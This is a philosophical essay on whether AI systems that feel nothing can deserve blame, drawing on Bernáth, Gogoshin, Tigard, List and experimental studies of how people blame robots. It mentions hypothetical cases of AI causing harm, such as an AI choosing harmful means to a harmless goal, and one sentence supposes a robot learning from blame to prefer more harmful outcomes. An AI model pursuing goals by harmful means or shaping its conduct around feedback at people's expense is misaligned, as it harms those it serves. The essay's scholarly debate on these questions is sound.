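Himma claims in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* that praise and censure make sense only for beings that can feel pride or shame, but he offers little argument for this. Pressing a chatbot's thumbs-up button can be rational if it improves the chatbot's later answers. Himma would presumably say that this is training rather than praise, but showing that he is right requires an account of what praise and blame are for.

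Bernáth (2021), in *Can Autonomous Agents Without Phenomenal Consciousness Be Morally Responsible?*, thinks that blame is meant to change people's conduct by making them feel painful moral emotions, such as guilt and shame. To support this, he asks readers to imagine blaming a woman who tells them she knows they are angry and have good reason to be. She sees that she should have acted differently and promises to do better, but she feels nothing.

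Bernáth expects that you would be baffled and wonder whether blaming her had any point, since explaining what was wrong with her conduct would have been enough. If she had done something truly evil, your anger would remain, and you would still want her to feel worse.

The example is well chosen, because the woman gives her accuser everything except the feeling. But it shows only that blaming her was pointless or unsatisfying, and she may still have deserved it. Similarly, a husband who apologises before his wife says anything makes her reproach unnecessary, but he was still to blame. And anyone who wants an evil woman to feel worse has presumably already decided that she is responsible.

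Something seems to be missing from the care robot's apology. When a person apologizes but feels nothing, we usually suspect that she doesn't mean it and will do the same thing again. This inference is less reliable for a machine. If the robot promised never to leave a patient in pain again and kept that promise for ten years, the promise would have been worth more than many tearful ones. The patient's daughter might still reasonably feel that nobody had been sorry for what happened to her mother.

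### The Extension Argument

Bernáth thinks that only a very good argument could outweigh the intuition that blame needs a target who can feel. He calls the most common candidate the Extension Argument, because it extends responsibility from people to machines. He finds its full form in the work of the legal theorist Jaap Hage and in several of Daniel Dennett's writings taken together. In simpler words than Bernáth's, it says:

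1. Adult humans and highly developed unconscious machines do not differ in their basic nature in any way that matters to moral responsibility.
2. If so, we should decide whether to hold either of them responsible by asking whether doing so has good results overall.
3. It could turn out that holding unconscious machines responsible has good results overall.
4. If holding a certain kind of being responsible has good results overall, then beings of that kind are responsible.
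5. So it could turn out that unconscious machines are morally responsible.

Hage defends the first premise by arguing that, as far as scientists know, only physical events cause other physical events. On this view, conscious experience as such makes no difference to what anyone does, so it can't be what makes humans responsible. The remaining premises draw more on Dennett, who thinks people behave better when they know others will hold them responsible, and that nobody would care about a kind of responsibility with no social use. Hage adds that a program could take its own potential responsibility into account when deciding what to do.

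Bernáth objects that anyone who accepts the first premise has little reason to accept the second and fourth. Accepting the first means giving up a widely shared moral intuition, that feeling matters to responsibility, because science has supposedly discredited it. The second and fourth also rest on moral intuitions, and far more people dispute those.

The best reply Bernáth can find for the argument's defenders is that moral intuitions are reliable unless science defeats them, and that science has defeated only this one. That reply needs extremely strong scientific evidence, and he argues that the evidence isn't strong enough. Physics no more requires experience to exist than it requires experience to have effects, so Hage's reasoning would also show that experience doesn't exist. A defender might answer that each of us knows from the inside that it exists, but it is just as obvious from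 the inside that the pain of hitting your finger with a hammer makes you pull your hand away. If the defender instead accepts that nobody experiences anything, it is hard to see what could make any result good or bad.

This is a strong objection to Hage, but it doesn't apply to everyone who thinks unfeeling machines could be responsible. Levy and Semler argue that responsibility depends on capacities an agent could have without experience, not that experience has no effects. Their claim is about morality and needs no support from physics.

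The fourth premise is the least plausible, whatever one thinks of science. A football coach may find that his team plays better when he blames the goalkeeper for every defeat, but this doesn't make the goalkeeper responsible for defeats in which he made no mistakes. As Bernáth says, people who want to know whether someone is responsible ask what happened at or before the time of the act, not what blaming them would achieve.

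### What blame asks of a wrongdoer

Producing guilt is only one of the purposes that philosophers have proposed for blame. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, surveys the main proposals. The last column of this table goes beyond the survey and asks whether an agent without feelings could do its part:

| Purpose of blame | Defended by | What the wrongdoer has to do | Possible without feeling? |
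|---|---|---|---|
| Making bad conduct less common | Dennett | Respond to the prospect of penalties | Yes |
| Making people more sensitive to moral reasons | Victoria McGeer, Manuel Vargas | Learn from others' reactions which reasons matter | Perhaps, if it learns the reasons and not just the penalties |
| Bringing the wrongdoer to see the wrong as the victim does | Miranda Fricker | Feel remorse | No |
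| Protesting against the attitude behind the act | Angela Smith and others | Acknowledge the protest, unless the community does so instead | Probably |
| Adjusting a damaged relationship | T. M. Scanlon | Help to repair the relationship | In part, since others can trust it less or more |
| Making clear what the wrongdoer now owes | Paulina Sliwa | Apologise and make amends | Amends yes, apology disputed |

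On communicative accounts, blame is a message that demands a response. Machines can receive messages and respond to them, but Fricker thinks this message is meant to produce remorse, which she describes as "a pained moral perception of the wrong one has done". Coleen Macnamara similarly holds that a wrongdoer takes in the message by feeling guilt and expressing it through amends. On either view, the robot can read the daughter's complaint but can't take it in as blame, because it feels nothing.

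One can treat blame as a message without requiring its recipient to feel guilt. The daughter wants the robot to recognise that it wronged her mother, accept that her complaint is fair, and act differently from now on. In people, guilt is good evidence that a complaint has had these effects, because someone who accepts that she has hurt another person usually feels bad about it. In a robot, one would have to look for other evidence, such as whether it now goes to rude patients as quickly as to polite ones. Fricker could answer that the pain of guilt is part of seeing the wrong, not merely evidence of it, which brings back the dispute between Véliz and Semler about moral understanding.

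### Robots as members of the community

In an earlier article, *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, Gogoshin (2021) makes the bolder claim that a robot that can reliably follow moral norms is a morally responsible agent and a member of the moral community. Gogoshin starts from the philosopher P. F. Strawson's idea that to be a responsible agent is to be a fit target of practices like resentment and gratitude, and then asks what these practices respond to.

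Suppose a man has promised to help a friend move house but stays at a sports bar to watch the end of a match. His friend's resentment hurts him, which gives him a reason to keep his promises in future. But the resentment isn't what made breaking the promise wrong, because it would have been wrong even if the friend had never minded. Gogoshin infers that blame directly trains people to behave well, but can't ensure that they do so for the right reasons. We can't see each other's reasons, so in practice we judge by conduct, and a robot that behaves well meets the same standard.

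This account underestimates how much people care about each other's states of mind, which they can't see. If a colleague knocks coffee over your laptop, you will react very differently depending on whether he tripped or did it on purpose, even though the damage is the same. Gogoshin also holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity that makes people responsible. This has the odd result that a career fraudster would be excused while someone who cheats once a year would be blamed.

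Gogoshin concedes that robots can't feel the sting of condemnation, feel guilty or receive forgiveness, all of which we want from a wrongdoer. Blaming them could therefore create a "blame vacuum" and encourage people to use them as scapegoats. Gogoshin replies partly by drawing on Angela Smith's distinction between being responsible and being someone whom it is appropriate to blame actively. Gogoshin adds that victims often get no satisfaction from human wrongdoers either, such as people struggling with addiction or mental illness. For both robot and human wrongdoers, Gogoshin proposes "alternative accountability structures", institutions that would help the victim and make sure that somebody meets the wrongdoer's obligations.

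Such an institution might investigate, compensate the patient left in pain and have the robot retrained. This seems an excellent idea, but the institution, not the robot, would answer to her. In the 2024 article, Gogoshin assumes that AI systems can't be responsible in the sense of deserving blame simply for what they did, and argues that society can do without this kind of responsibility. That may be true, but it doesn't make the robot accountable in the ordinary sense.

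Daniel Tigard defends a more flexible view in *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021). He applies Shoemaker's three kinds of responsibility to machines. The care robot might then be answerable for choosing the linen cupboard, because it can explain its choice, without being accountable for it. Tigard admits that his ways of holding machines responsible differ from the robust kinds we apply to people, and that sanctions are less likely to work on an AI system that has surpassed humans in general intelligence. In *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities* (2021), he says that AI is not close enough to us to be a candidate for the same sorts of responsibility.

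Tigard also gives priority to a community's practices over facts about the individual agent. A well-known difficulty is that a community can be wrong about who is responsible. If the jury had convicted Kenneth Parks because it didn't believe in violent sleepwalking, it would have made a terrible mistake, and he still would not have been responsible. Tigard could answer that our practices include standards for correcting such mistakes, and they surely do. But those standards also apply to machines, so we still have to find out whether they require a responsible agent to feel.

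### Companies and the people in them

Companies already seem to be accountable agents without feelings of their own. If a chemical company saves money by dumping untreated waste in a river, people blame the company and a court may fine it, even though nobody expects the company itself to feel guilty.

*Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* (Courtenage, 2023) explains how such a company can meet the usual conditions of responsibility. Its committees present options, its policies include a notion of harm, and its votes produce a decision that may not belong to any one person. *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?* (Hess, 2018) argues that firms can satisfy even demanding versions of Immanuel Kant's ethics without phenomenal consciousness, for example by giving themselves principles and acting out of respect for the moral law. Christian List applies the comparison to AI. In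 Gogoshin's summary, List argues that an artificial agent is responsible if it can make and act on moral judgments, obtain the information it needs for them, and control its choices. A company can meet the first condition through its compliance department, and List sees no reason in principle why a machine couldn't meet it too.

The comparison assumes that companies don't feel anything, which is very plausible, though not everyone agrees. In *What is it like to be a group agent?* (2016), List tentatively argues that they don't, using integrated information theory. The results of the Cogitate experiment went against some of that theory's predictions about the brain, so most people will find List's conclusion more convincing than his argument for it.

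A more serious objection is that a company's members can feel. An engineer who has seen the dead fish may be so upset that she raises the matter with the board, and the directors may be ashamed when the newspapers find out. Hess allows that firms can draw on information that comes from empathy, but the empathy is their members'. When a court fines the company, it is the shareholders who mind losing the money. Sparrow could therefore say that we punish people through the company.

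This can't be the whole explanation, though. The shareholders may have known nothing about the waste, and blaming them would be unfair. The company still owes the clean-up after every director who approved the dumping has retired. So its obligation doesn't depend on anyone's guilty feelings, although people with feelings may be the reason it attends to its obligations at all.

To separate the two, one can imagine the chemical company replacing its staff with AI systems one by one. University of Oxford's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* describes a future Boeing with artificial engineers, managers and inspectors, and warns against assuming that we could hold such groups responsible in the same way as human ones. After the chemical company's last human employee left, the company would still owe the clean-up, and a court could still take its money to pay for it. But resenting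 the company would now seem about as strange as resenting the care robot. The example of companies therefore supports the idea that an unfeeling agent can owe repair and face sanctions, but gives much less support to the idea that it can deserve resentment.

Courtenage also distinguishes companies from machines, but on the basis of control. A machine's designers determine the beliefs and desires from which it chooses, which he compares to secretly manipulating a person. A company avoids this problem because its human members choose freely. He allows that machines might avoid it too if their designers left enough undetermined. If the care robot's makers trained it to put tidiness first, much of the daughter's anger should go to them, whether or not the robot feels anything.

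### How people blame machines in experiments

Philosophers often appeal to what "we" would feel about a guilty robot, and psychologists have begun to check. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, recruited 614 people in the United States and analysed the answers of the 513 who passed an attention check and didn't rush. Each participant read one version of a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. The versions differed in three ways:

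- Jarvis was a human employee, a company, or a robot with AI "who can take his own decisions".
- Jarvis knew about the pollution or did not.
- The season was dry and many people fell seriously ill, or it was rainy and nobody did.

Participants rated on seven-point scales how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved. The table shows how much of the variation in their ratings each factor explains, after one sets aside what the other factors explain:

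| Factor | Wrongness | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| Human, company or robot | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| Knew or didn't know | 18.9% | 21.9% |
| Harm or no harm | 1.8% | 0.2% |

Jarvis's knowledge mattered far more than what kind of agent it was. This is a problem for Gogoshin's view that blame responds only to behaviour, because the behaviour was the same throughout. In real life, though, nobody tells us what a wrongdoer knew. The result fits much better with the idea that accountability depends on the information an agent has.

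Stuart and Kneer also tested whether people meant it literally when they said that a robot knew something. They offered participants milder descriptions, such as that Jarvis "had information" about the pollution or that he "knew" it in quotation marks. If people had been speaking loosely about the robot, they should have preferred these descriptions, but they were as willing to say that the robot knew, or was aware, as they were to say so of the human.

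Stuart and Kneer were surprised that, when people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the human or the company, and also less than they blamed the robot when nobody fell ill. The second difference was small, and statistically significant only when the robot knew about the pollution. The researchers favour the explanation that serious harm makes people look for a human being who is really responsible. If so, the blame people assign to a robot in a harmless case may not be entirely serious. A robot that learned from such reactions might also come to prefer the more harmful outcomes.

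### Agency without experience

Psychologists who study how people perceive minds often distinguish two dimensions. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) describes them as agency (capacities like planning, remembering and self-control) and experience (capacities like pain, joy and hunger). People tend to rate a typical human high on both, a dog high on experience but low on agency, and a robot moderate on agency but low on experience.

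These dimensions seem to play different moral roles. According to *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), agency capacities support decisions and moral responsibility, while experience capacities underlie moral consideration. This suggests that most people tie blame to what an agent can do and protection to what it can feel, which is roughly what someone who gives the informational answer would hope. But the pattern comes from ratings of very different beings, and it doesn't show that people would hold a being responsible if they were certain it had no experience at all. In Shepherd's experiment, participants were much less willing to say that the machine Sal acted freely when they read that he wasn't conscious.

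Newer experiments suggest that perceived autonomy matters to blame. In the first study of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a user gave an AI system a harmless goal, and the system chose harmful means that led to financial losses. Participants blamed the AI more than the user, and 20% mentioned its autonomy when explaining their ratings. But they also rated the AI as more of a cause of the losses, and it acted closer in time to the losses than the user did, so their blame ratings may partly reflect judgments about causation.

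*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) examines the opposite tendency, in which people hold a human more responsible when the human's teammate is an AI system. It proposes that this happens because observers see the AI as less free to act independently, whatever mental abilities they think it has. The two findings are compatible, since people seem to blame an AI system when it acts on its own and to blame the human when the system appears to be working within limits that others have set.

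Earlier results are harder to reconcile. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors assign fault for generative AI, reviews several of them. In one experiment, people blamed the automated driver less when two drivers shared control of a car and both made a mistake. In another, people blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested. In a third, which used stories based on real AI failures, participants judged that the AI had done more wrong when the failure was a moral violation, but they didn't think worse of the organisation, the programmers or the users. That should worry anyone who hopes that blaming a machine won't reduce the blame its makers receive. People may also judge blame and payment differently. In yet another study, they held both developers and users responsible for harm but expected developers to pay more.

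### What the surveys can settle

Such experiments are good evidence about how people talk about machines and what they are likely to do when one causes harm. They also count against the claim that nobody can make sense of blaming a machine, because hundreds of ordinary people did it without apparent difficulty. As Stuart and Kneer point out, lawmakers and engineers need to know that people blame machines, even if those people are mistaken.

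Surveys can't show that a machine deserves blame, and Stuart and Kneer don't claim that they can. Widely held views about blame can be wrong, as when most people thought it proper to blame women for bewitching cattle. The surveys are weak evidence even of what people mean by accountability, since someone who gives a robot 5 out of 7 for blame may mean only that the fault lay in the robot and not in the fertiliser. To find out whether participants consider the robot accountable, researchers would have to ask them whether it owes anyone an apology, whether resentment would be fair, and whether shutting it down would be a punishment or just a precaution.

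A follower of Strawson could give public opinion more weight. Bernáth suggests that defenders of responsible machines drop the Extension Argument and argue instead that a moral community's practices determine who is responsible, so machines would be responsible if people spontaneously came to blame them as they blame each other. But he adds that people may be unable to blame a machine in this way without also regarding it as conscious. A survey could test this. Stuart and Kneer asked participants whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and whether he wanted it, but not whether he could feel anything. If the participants who blamed the robot most were also those who thought it had feelings, their answers would support Himma.
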